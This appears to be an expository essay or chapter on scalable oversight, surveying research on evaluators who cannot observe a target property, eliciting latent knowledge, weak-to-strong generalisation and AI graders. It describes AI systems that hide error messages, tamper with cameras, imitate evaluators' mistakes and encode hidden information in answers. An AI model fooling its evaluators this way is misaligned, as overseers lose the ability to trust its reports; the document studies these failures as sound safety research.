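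In the simplest version of training, the system received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight, and +1 for reaching any diamond or a ghost without oversight. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts without oversight. Without oversight, the reward was +1 for both kinds of square, so it carried no information about whether a square was a diamond or a ghost. According to the paper, no reward function could have specified the desired behaviour in this setting.

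The researchers did better by changing how the system learned from the reward. When an episode ended under oversight, they sent the resulting changes to one part of the network for diamonds and another for ghosts, and afterwards used only the diamond part. This had some success even with oversight at 1 per cent. The method still needs some episodes in which the type of square is known, and the paper describes the setting as simplistic and narrow.

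### Learning from an evaluator's mistakes

In both examples, the reward had the same blind spot as the evaluation. A learner that knew what the evaluators had failed to see might be able to correct for it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of what a system does and judges it by what she believes happened. In one example, an AI assistant that can suppress error messages has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads only the log. If the log does not mention the second piece of software, the assistant may have skipped it, or may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator thinks that hiding is unlikely, standard training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

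Lang and colleagues then ask what a learner could infer about the evaluator's objective if it knew exactly what she would believe after seeing each log. Her choices sometimes determine the objective, apart from a constant that makes no difference, but in other cases several objectives would lead to exactly the same choices, and no amount of feedback can separate them. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the values of these two outcomes, and the learner might still conclude that suppressing errors is very valuable.

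In four simulated settings, they tested a learner that took the evaluator's beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three, while the standard method found it in none, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. They also prove that if the choices do determine the objective, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred objective.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends this analysis to evaluators who think about behaviour in terms of its features. The evaluator's objective gives each feature a weight. The true value of a behaviour depends on the features it has, but her feedback depends on the features she believes it has. She may be wrong about a feature because she did not see the behaviour, or because she saw it but could not tell whether it had the feature.

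In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator fails to detect a vulnerability in code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values a working program at 2 and a vulnerability at −3. Program P works but has a vulnerability she misses, and program Q works and has none. She rates both at 2, so a naive learner concludes that the vulnerability does not matter. A learner that knows she missed it will not conclude this, but it cannot find out how much the vulnerability matters. Now add program S, which works and has the same vulnerability in a form she notices. She rates S at −1. The learner can infer the weight of −3 from the difference between S and Q, and then work out that P is also worth −1, although she rated it at 2.

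So feedback can sometimes reveal the true objective even in cases that the evaluator misjudges. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the learner's own knowledge that P is vulnerable is now one of the observations that determine the reward. According to the paper, the learner can describe behaviour with a richer set of features than the evaluator's, as long as that set can express both her features and her beliefs about them. But the evaluator must detect each kind of bad feature at least some of the time.

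The overseer does not meet this condition for K. Suppose she thinks that every new design has a 50 per cent chance of having K. K then adds the same amount to her estimate of every design. This amount cancels out when she compares two designs, so her verdicts would be the same whether she cared about K a great deal or not at all. She could tell the learner that K matters, but something other than her verdicts would have to connect the word "K" with the right feature. The designs in the original batch are an exception, because she saw which group the system put each of them in.

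### Rewarding something that goes with the property

People often measure things they cannot observe directly, so the overseer might reward something that correlates with K. The buyer cannot see which tomatoes are red, but suppose red tomatoes are sweeter and sweet tomatoes bring customers back. He could taste some of the tomatoes the apprentice picks, or pay her a bonus at the end of the month if customers return. Either way, his observations would contain some information about K, and so could his rewards.

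This is a good reply, and it is consistent with the argument, since tastes and sales figures are observations too. But the buyer now relies on a correlation that he did not learn about by naming K. He needs to know its direction, because if sweet tomatoes were usually green, he would be teaching the apprentice the wrong thing. He also needs some idea of how strong the correlation is and whether it will hold for the tomatoes she will pick.

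The original sorting could provide this knowledge. The buyer knows which of his two trays holds the tomatoes with K, so he could learn to recognise K by tasting some from each. Or he could test them with a light meter and, if its readings separate the two trays, use it on the new crate. The overseer can do much the same with machines. Suppose she builds 100 from each group of designs and finds that 90 from the group with K run cool, compared with 20 from the other group. For designs like these, if both groups are equally common, knowing whether a machine runs cool gives about 0.4 bits of information about whether its design has K.

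The system may have put some designs in the wrong group, which would make her evidence less reliable. The evidence also covers only designs similar to those in the batch. To trust the correlation for other designs, she would want to know why designs with K run cool. Engineers can say when a mercury thermometer will stop working because they understand how heat makes mercury expand and know the temperature at which it freezes. A comparable explanation for K would require some understanding of K, which the overseer may not have.

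She could also look for agreement. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) proposes using the mutual information between different agents' reports to score reports that nobody can verify. Distorting a report tends to lose information, which lowers the agent's score. If two systems that cannot communicate sort new designs in the same way, they are probably both responding to something in the designs. But their agreement doesn't show that they are responding to K, since two colour-blind apprentices who both sort tomatoes by weight will also agree.

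Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements with a few high-effort ones in which the evaluator sees everything. This would be a good way to check a correlation if a high-effort judgement could settle whether a case has the property. For K, there may be no judgement that could settle this, however much effort went into it.

In some cases the overseer can stop trying to reward K. If the buyer only wants customers to return, he can reward that and ignore the trays. The overseer needs the correlation if she cares about K for its own sake, or if K's important consequences would come too late to affect training.

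Training can also break a correlation that was reliable when an overseer checked it. In ordinary videos, a hand that appears closed around an object is nearly always holding it, and someone who checked a thousand clips would probably have found very few exceptions. When OpenAI's evaluators rewarded that appearance, the robot learned to make its hand look closed around an object it wasn't holding.

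## Noticing when a different property has taken its place

When OpenAI's evaluators rewarded what looked like a grasp, training substituted one property for another. Substitution happens when a system comes to track some property J instead of K, the property the overseer named, and still passes her checks. The name "K" still refers to K, and her rulebook still requires K, but the system follows J.

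Suppose the sorter comes back and works for the buyer through the winter. Her eyesight is failing, so she starts sorting by feel. In most crates the green tomatoes are firmer than the red ones, so she puts the soft ones on the left. The buyer repeats his old test, marking the tomatoes and mixing them up, and she divides them the same way again. The test shows that she is responding to something in the fruit, and she still is. He may notice that the tomatoes in the left tray feel softer, but for all he knows, tomatoes with K are softer.

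If he still had the first crate, he could catch her by having her sort it again. Those tomatoes were all equally firm, and he knows which tray each belonged in, so a sorter who went by firmness could not reproduce the original division. The tomatoes will have rotted, but the overseer can keep the original design files and mix them in with new ones to see whether the system still sorts them the same way. This is probably the overseer's best check. It fails if J and K coincide on all the original designs, or if the system recognises the old files and repeats its old answers.

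### What a run of correct answers can rule out

An overseer needs one case and its right answer to find a mistaken verdict, but to find a substitution she needs a case on which J and K differ. She does not know where to look for such a case because she does not know what J is.

Suppose J differs from K on a fraction d of the cases she can check, and she checks n of them at random. The chance that she finds no difference is (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is 1 per cent, that chance is 0.37 after 100 checks and 0.05 after 300.

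| J differs from K on | 100 checks miss it | 300 checks miss it | 3,000 checks miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of checkable cases | 0.37 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1% of checkable cases | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| no checkable cases | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As a rule of thumb, she needs about 3/d checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a difference. After 300 checks without one, she can be fairly confident that J and K differ on less than 1 per cent of cases like those she checked.

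That may not be enough if the system also designs the machines. Suppose 1 per cent of possible designs have J but lack K, and the system searches through 500 designs for the one that scores best. The chance that at least one of them has J but lacks K is over 99 per cent. If such designs are also cheaper or faster, the system will tend to choose one, even though the overseer would rarely see one in a random sample.

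In the bottom row of the table, J and K differ only where the overseer cannot check, so she cannot tell them apart however many checks she makes. She also cannot use her results to estimate how often they differ in the cases she cannot check, unless she has some reason to think those cases resemble the ones she can.

Even when the overseer finds a wrong answer, it may not reveal a substitution. A sorter with good eyesight occasionally puts a green tomato on the left by accident. One error in 300 could be a slip by a system that tracks K, or the first sign that the system tracks J instead. To tell which, she would have to collect several errors and work out what they have in common.

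### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the best-known study of this difficulty, describes an imaginary AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the vault's many locks, doors and other devices. The system contains a predictor that uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions that lead to footage people like.

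Some of those actions would protect the diamond. Others would replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it kept showing a diamond after a thief had taken the real one. The footage might be identical in each case. But to predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report what it represents in this way. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second part, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

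The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy episodes. A weak AI runs the vault, any attempt at tampering is clumsy, and people can label the answers with confidence. The hope is that a reporter which answers these questions correctly will also answer correctly about episodes that people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the easy episodes:

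- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they are inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

If a plan fools the human observer, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Here K is the property that the diamond is on the pedestal, and J is the property that it seems to be there to a person who has watched the footage. The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same score. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their internal numbers, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious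 which reporter it would find. If people mislabel even one easy episode, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support installing them. But they don't want to depend on adding sensors, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool any set of them. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to guard a diamond from the system that is supposed to protect it.

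The vault's owners are much better placed than the overseer. They know what it is for a diamond to be on a pedestal, and can recognise this in all but the hard episodes. Christiano and colleagues chose the example partly because such facts are straightforward and raise no philosophical difficulties. The overseer, by contrast, cannot recognise K in any new design, and may not understand what K is.

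### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues formalised this problem with causal influence diagrams. They call a system an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct rather than the answer it believes. The human simulator is one example, but the evaluator could also be a grading program. They count an answer as honest if the system considers it the most probable. They call a system robustly capable if it chooses the answers that best meet its objective under every change of conditions considered.

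In their first theorem, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training conditions, the system's best guess about her verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an engineer who checks programs is too easily impressed by neat comments, and that she passes 90 per cent of programs with neat comments and no tests, though only 30 per cent of them are correct. A system that knows these figures will believe that such a program is probably faulty, but it has a 90 per cent chance of matching her verdict if it answers "correct". Because the reward goes to whichever answer matches her verdict, a system that is good at earning reward will answer "correct".

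Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer always judged correctly but pressed the wrong button one time in ten, the honest answer, "faulty", would match her verdict with probability 0.66, so it would still be more likely to match than the other answer.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong in some other conditions. In training, an objective that rewards true answers and an objective that rewards matching the evaluator reward exactly the same answers. A system that pursues the second objective everywhere is therefore also among the best possible systems by the first objective, as long as it stays in training conditions. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A strategy that is indifferent between all systems that are robustly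 capable in training may therefore produce the system that matches the evaluator, which will repeat her errors as soon as she starts to make them.

These theorems hold even when every variable has a unique name that the developers and the system share. In the weather example, a system that gives a false answer about the sunshine still understands the word "sunshine". It may have an accurate estimate of the sunshine but report what the evaluator would conclude. Both theorems would likewise apply if an overseer had fixed exactly what "K" refers to and taught the system to use the word just as she does.

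Economists have designed payments that make honesty the best strategy. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain that this would not solve the problem, because the auctioneer has to hand over the object each time, whereas developers want a system that stays honest after training, when no reward depends on its answers. Other schemes pay forecasters according to how well their stated probabilities fit what happened, but those need the true outcome as an input, and the overseer cannot supply it for K.

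### Dictionaries that fit every answer

Suppose a reporter were guaranteed never to simulate its evaluator and to answer only by translating. It would read its answers off the predictor's internal state, using a dictionary that pairs human words with parts of that state. It might still not use the intended dictionary, because training tests only whether the dictionary makes the teacher's answers come out true, and many dictionaries may do that.

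Kurt Gödel proved a general version of this: in standard first-order logic, any consistent set of sentences has an interpretation that makes all of them true. So as long as a teacher's answers don't contradict each other, some interpretation will fit them. It is much harder to find the interpretation the teacher had in mind, in which "diamond" stands for diamonds.

In a large network, many unintended dictionaries can fit the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher has answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the diamond, and the predictor contains ten million internal switches that are unrelated to diamonds and on or off at random. Each switch has about one chance in a million of matching all 20 answers, so around ten will match by luck. Another 20 answers would probably eliminate them all, but a dictionary can also pair a word with a combination of switches, and there are vastly more combinations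 than switches. No number of easy questions will eliminate a switch that records whether the camera shows a diamond, because that switch always gives the right answer in easy episodes. And if the teacher makes mistakes, a dictionary that reproduces them fits the answers better than the intended one does.

Researchers have run into the same difficulty when testing whether a neural network carries out an algorithm by looking for a map between the network's internal values and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that such maps always exist if nothing restricts them, and reports experiments in which complex maps fitted algorithms to networks that could not do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the philosophical consequences of a similar result, that under minimal conditions every neural network implements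 every algorithm if the map may take any form. The overseer would therefore learn nothing from finding "K" in the system with an unrestricted map.

The natural remedy is to allow only simple maps, which would exclude most of the lucky combinations of switches. But the intended dictionary might be complicated too, particularly if the system divides up the world very differently from the way people do. A limit strict enough to exclude the unintended dictionaries might then also exclude the intended one.

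There is also some reason to expect good translations to exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but use different hidden variables to explain it. They give simple conditions under which one agent can be sure that its hidden variables are a function of the other's, and prove that the result still holds under small departures from those conditions. They also point out that people can understand one another, and that different AI systems seem to arrive at similar concepts.

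If the owners' concept of a diamond meets these conditions, something in the predictor's state determines whether a diamond is there, and a faithful dictionary could pick it out. This supports the optimist, though it leaves open which dictionary training will find. The theorem is less useful to the overseer because it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, and a system that recognises K may be able to predict a good deal that she cannot.

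### Whether training would favour the substitute

Friedl and colleagues prove in their second theorem that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not that it will, and they give no probability. An indifferent strategy might also produce a system that answers honestly except on 29 February, if no training took place on that date. Nobody worries much about this, because real training is not indifferent between all the systems that fit the data. An evaluation simulator is a more serious concern than the leap-year system because the feedback comes from an evaluator. How worried the overseer should be depends on which systems training tends to produce.

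There is evidence that training favours simple solutions. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite experiments in which neural networks fitted simpler patterns earlier in training. They suggest that if a system already has a concept close to what its trainers want, using that concept may be the simplest way to fit their feedback, even where the feedback contains errors. Strong systems trained by weaker ones do sometimes correct the weaker systems' mistakes. The direct translator might well be simpler than the human simulator in this sense, because the predictor already represents where the diamond is and the translator only has to look it up. The human simulator needs an account of what people notice in a video and what they conclude from it, and a system trained only on footage of a vault may contain no such account. Christiano and colleagues found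 it plausible at first sight that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer.

An account of human judgement could instead be simpler than a dictionary that translates the system's concepts into ours. A system that has learned from large amounts of human writing already contains a good deal of information about how people judge things. One account of human judgement would serve for every question, while a dictionary needs entries for many concepts, and each entry becomes more complicated as the system's way of representing the world moves further from ours. Nobody knows how to make this comparison for a real system.

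In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues' organisation, held a contest for ways to make training favour the direct translator. *ELK prize results* describes the main families among 197 proposals, with a counterexample to each. One proposal considers a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. In a series of attempts, the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and no one watching could notice. At that attempt the human simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "still there", although the events in the room have barely changed since the previous one. The direct translator gives the same answer throughout. Training might therefore penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

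The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but may make it describe a very different world, so the direct translator's answers would also change sharply for this predictor.

Another popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task, because true answers should be more useful than simulated ones. But the reporter could use its answers as a code. Wherever people are unsure of the truth, it could choose answers that pass on the information the second AI needs, whether or not those answers are true.

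These counterexamples are less damaging than they may sound. The Alignment Research Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can describe one possible system on which the proposal fails. Nobody has shown that the systems people actually build store the world as a list of sentences, and a penalty on jumps might work well on them. But an overseer who adopted it would have to check whether it had worked, and for K she would have no hard cases with known answers to test it on.

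Experiments can at least show which property current methods pick up when a prompt names one and nobody supplies labels for it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with political statements rated separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, two unrelated properties. The prompt told a small language model which one to judge, but most methods found political leaning either way, because it was more salient to the model. With comments from a news site, methods tended to pick up toxicity instead of other features. In a third test, the model had to choose the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and it did worse when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Methods that used labels from an easier task also did worse under these conditions. No method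 was reliable, and combining methods only partly helped.

Canavan and colleagues could tell which property each method had found because they had the correct labels for both. Without the accuracy labels, they would have seen only a model that sorted statements consistently and confidently when prompted about accuracy.

This bias towards salient properties might help the overseer. She named K by pointing to a distinction the system was already drawing, so K may be among the properties most salient to it. An ordinary human preference can be less salient. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only to pick the better poem, and the label-free method did no better than guessing. But K may not stay salient. If the overseer goes on to reward the system for pleasing her,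 whatever pleases her will become more salient to it, and her next round of training may pick up that property instead of K.

Harris and colleagues accept that training will often instil an evaluator's systematic errors, because a simple bad habit such as agreeing with the user can account for much of the feedback. They propose describing the evaluator's weakness in each training prompt and then, after training, describing an evaluator without it. In a small test, a language model judged users' answers to one-digit sums. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while endorsing one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated. When the researchers afterwards described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the rate of false agreement averaged 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without the descriptions.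 The method worked well in six of nine runs, but in the other three the model went on agreeing with wrong answers.

In their other test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles. The model scored 82.0 per cent for even-handedness before it saw the articles. Afterwards, it scored 64.8 per cent with correct descriptions of the slant and 49.8 per cent without any.

This method would give the name "K" a use, because after training the overseer could write in her prompts that an evaluator who recognises K will grade the answers. But Harris and colleagues knew exactly how each reward was wrong and described the error accurately, and the improvement disappeared when they shuffled the descriptions at random. The overseer does not know how her verdicts depart from K, so she cannot write accurate descriptions for the training prompts. Also, the model in the first test could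 presumably already do one-digit addition, and the researchers could check its sums.

### Extending a concept one case at a time

The overseer might hope for a procedure that extends a concept to new cases and guarantees that no other concept will take its place, instead of searching for a substitute after training. Alignment researchers call this automated ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world.

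Suppose the question is "Is the diamond in the vault?" and people can answer it perfectly in an easy set of cases. The procedure receives answers only for those cases, and it must produce a reporter that is both safe and helpful. A safe reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes. A helpful reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

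These conditions look modest, but a procedure that met them could be used again and again. Any new yes is certain to be right, so people can add that case to the easy set and run the procedure on the larger set. If the procedure always finds another yes as long as there is one to find, it can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly. A few thousand labels from simple episodes would then have led, in principle, to a perfect judge of the question. (The process might never finish if there are infinitely many cases.)

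This seems too good to be true, because people often have to decide how a concept applies to something new, and their decision depends on what they care about. Suppose a plan for the vault would replace the diamond's carbon atoms with other carbon atoms, one by one, until none of the originals were left. A jeweller who means to sell the diamond would say it was still there, but someone who inherited it from her grandmother might say it was gone. The labels from the simple episodes contain no information about what either of them values, so a procedure that gave each of them the right answer would have to learn their values from somewhere else. The procedure could decline to answer, but it would seem to need the same knowledge to tell that it should decline in this case and not when someone merely moves the diamond to another shelf.

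The argument suggests that no such procedure exists, but is far from proving it. We can limit the question to cases where it has a definite answer. For example, if a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy, the meaning of "diamond" is not in doubt, and the vault's owners are mostly worried about thieves. The repeated process might extend the easy set a long way but stop before reaching the strange cases. The argument also depends on the procedure continuing to work from every larger easy set, which is a much stronger assumption than that it works from the first.

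However, the safety condition has to be very strict. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of letting in a false yes, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be only 37 per cent, and any false yes would affect the training in every later round.

The puzzle about values is less pressing for K. Once "K" refers to a definite property, whether a design has it doesn't depend on what the overseer cares about. But she would still need an easy set to start from, and she has only the original designs, assuming the system sorted them correctly. She would also need a proof that the procedure is safe, because she cannot check any of the new designs it would classify as having K.

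## Letting a system that grasps the property act on it or grade it

So far the overseer has been trying to teach K to a system. But she coined the name by pointing to a distinction that a system was already drawing, and a system that grasps K does not need to learn it from her. The buyer could not train his apprentice because he never knew when to tip her. While the original sorter's eyesight was good, he could have told her that "K" was his word for whatever feature she had used to sort the first crate, and asked her to put the tomatoes with K on the left.

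If this objection is right, the argument about training signals may be sound but matter little in practice. The overseer could put the name in an instruction to the system that does the work, such as "choose designs that have K". She could also put it in a grading rule for a second system, which would score the designs the first one chooses.

### The name in an instruction

One premise of the argument was that the name is the same in every case and so does not separate the cases. But the system receives the instruction i together with a design x, and its output f(i, x) depends on both. Even if i never changes, f(i, x) can carry a full bit about whether x has K, provided that the system can recognise K, whether or not the overseer can.

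People often give instructions like this. A patient can ask a pharmacist for a painkiller that is safe to take with her other tablets without knowing what makes drugs interact. Instructing an AI system in this way relies on the kind of deference Putnam described, with the system in the forester's place.

The instruction works only if the system connects "K" with the right property. The overseer can explain that K is the distinction the system drew between the original designs. But a system may be unable to identify a distinction it draws, just as people recognise a friend's voice without knowing which features they rely on. She could also include the original designs in the instruction, sorted into their two groups. The system would then have to work out K from examples, and any property J that coincides with K on those designs would fit them equally well.

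The system also has to do what the instruction asks. Developers train language models to follow instructions by rewarding outputs that people think followed them, such as a fifty-word summary when someone asked for one. This training may produce an evaluation simulator, which would respond to a request for designs that have K by choosing designs the overseer would accept as having K. Since she cannot recognise K, those could be almost any designs.

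So the argument about training signals still partly applies to the instruction. No reward has to depend on K, but earlier rewards must have produced a habit of following instructions that extends to K. This still helps the overseer, because she needs one general habit instead of a separate training signal for each property, and she can test that habit on thousands of instructions whose results she can check.

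Some evidence suggests that a description can steer a system beyond the cases in its training. In the arithmetic test by Harris and colleagues, the training prompts never described an evaluator with a suggestibility below 50 per cent, yet describing one with zero suggestibility after training reduced false agreement. Across the whole range, false agreement rose with the described evaluator's suggestibility. The model had apparently learned what the scale meant and could extend it. An overseer who wrote "the evaluator recognises K" would need the model to extrapolate further, because the training prompts contain no scale that leads from evaluators who cannot recognise K to one who can.

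### The name in a grading rule

The overseer may still want rewards that depend on K, perhaps because the system that grasps K is too slow or expensive for everyday use and she wants to train a cheaper one. She can then use the first system to grade the second's outputs.

The method goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, who worked at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers as harmful. Their grading procedure had five steps:

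1. The assistant writes two answers to a request, which often comes from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers.
2. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and a written principle. One principle asks which answer is less harmful, and tells the model to prefer what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.
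3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the label for the pair records an 80 per cent preference for A.
4. They train a third model, the preference model, to predict the labels. It can then give a score to any single answer.
5. They train the assistant with this score as its reward.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and had a feedback model judge each of 182,831 pairs of answers by one principle drawn at random. They used human judgements to train the assistant to be helpful, but relied on the feedback model's understanding of words such as "harmful" to train it to be harmless. Paid raters found this assistant less harmful than assistants trained with human labels for harm.

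The argument about training signals already allowed for such a grader, because the overseer's process observes the grader's verdict along with everything else it observes. If the verdict depends on K, the reward can too. The overseer then has operational access to K, meaning that her process has a procedure for getting K-dependent verdicts on cases, even though she cannot recognise K herself.

Training hard against a grader tends to exploit the grader's mistakes. Bai and colleagues found that when they trained the assistant for too long, it became too harsh or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies. They noticed because anyone can see that such reassurance is out of place in most conversations. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. Suppose instead that a system trained against a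 K-grader starts adding an extra bracket near the base of every design. The overseer could see the bracket, but she would not know whether it belonged in designs with K or merely raised the grader's score.

More recently, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reduced the written rule to a single statement, that one output was more helpful, harmless and honest than another, and applied it to 5,000 pairs of outputs with no human labels. The method searches for a set of labels where the model can predict each label from all the others and no labels contradict each other, as they would if A were better than B and B better than A. The researchers trained a grader on these labels, then used it to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. When another model scored the results, this assistant did as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better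 on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

The same work also tested a property that people recognised poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people picked the man's post 60 per cent of the time, and a model trained by this method did so 80 per cent of the time. If both kinds of mistake were equally common, a human verdict carried about 0.03 bits and the model's about 0.28, nearly ten times as much. This is encouraging for an overseer who can barely recognise K, but the people in this test knew what they were looking for, and the researchers could count the correct answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

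A good grader should also be unsure when a question has no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as claims about what a government ought to do. They wanted extreme scores for the mathematics and middling scores for the opinions. Some methods sorted the mathematics well, but every method spread its scores for the opinions nearly as widely as its scores for the mathematics. If an overseer asked such a grader about a design to which K did not apply, the grader would probably still give a confident verdict.

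### Flawed labels and a more capable student

Suppose now that the overseer recognises K badly but better than chance. She could label designs as well as she can and hope that a system which grasps K will learn what she means despite her mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model as the overseer and a large one as the system.

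They first trained the small model on correct labels for some task, which made it a mediocre judge of new cases. It labelled a fresh set of cases, and they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do the task. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the large model recovers when it learns from the small one:

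(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
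| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Improvement of about 10–20% |

The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. To improve results on the language tasks, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For chess, they used a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the one that taught it. For chatbot answers, they first had the student read the conversations without any labels, which may have made the relevant concepts more salient. None of these methods worked everywhere, and results were weakest on the task closest to how developers train assistants.

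Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, but Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would hold for human supervisors. Their students had never learned to predict what a small language model would get wrong, whereas a system that has read a great deal of human writing may find human mistakes much easier to predict, and so easier to copy. They also point out that their models had probably read human discussions of many of the tasks, and that knowledge a system worked out for itself might be harder to draw out. In a small test of this second worry, they used an old image classifier to supervise a model trained on unlabelled pictures, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

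A more basic difference from the overseer is that each weak supervisor had learned from correct labels, so its verdicts carried some information about the right property. If the overseer's verdicts on new designs are no better than chance, training a student on them favours K no more than its opposite. The method can improve on a poor ability to recognise K, but it needs some ability to start with. The overseer could still use the original designs, whose groups she knows, but she would again be teaching from a small batch of examples that may also fit J.

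Later theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this. The paper proves upper and lower limits on the student's errors, and concludes that the supervisor needs to be fairly accurate and well calibrated. It also warns against training the student for too long, since the student will begin to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen on the language tasks, where stopping at the best moment instead of training to the end raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points. They found that moment by looking at the correct labels, which they describe as cheating, and an overseer could not do this for K.

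According to another theorem in the 2025 work, a student that learns to match a supervisor's numerical predictions will, under certain assumptions, improve on the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The overseer could measure this disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but a student that had learned J would disagree with her too. The theorem's assumptions rule out a student that disagrees with its supervisor and is no better, so she would have to know that they held for K before she could take disagreement as a sign of success.

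Results have continued to improve. *Trust Functions* (2026) claims "near-lossless" generalisation for a method in which the student learns when to trust its weak teacher. But verifying that claim requires knowing how well the student would have done with correct labels.

### Asking a second system

The overseer might check one system's verdicts against another's. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tried this with pairs of language models. One model answers a question, and the other reads the question and answer and assigns a probability to each piece of the answer, given everything before it. If the answer has T pieces and the second model assigns them probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

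exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

A high score means the second model assigns the answer a low probability. In one example, the first model's output gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model assigns "1942" a low probability, which correctly flags the mistake.

Gorbett and Jana report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, the second model's score averaged 0.73, while a measure of the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.59. The first model's uncertainty doesn't help when that model is confidently wrong, and a second model may catch some of those mistakes. On school mathematics problems the difference was smaller, 0.62 against 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting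 passage, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better, 0.78 against 0.75.

They also asked the second model whether the answer was correct, which is closer to grading by a named property. This scored only 0.52 on MMLU and 0.60 on the mathematics. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and the larger graders that developers now use may well do much better. Still, the comparison shows that a model can contain information about a property that asking about it by name does not bring out. An overseer who got useless answers about K therefore could not conclude that the system did not grasp it.

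The method failed when both models made the same mistakes. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the score fell to 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge. On MMLU, using a second model more accurate than the first made no clear difference, and pairs of similar size from different developers did very well. But on trivia questions with a supporting passage, more accurate second models helped.

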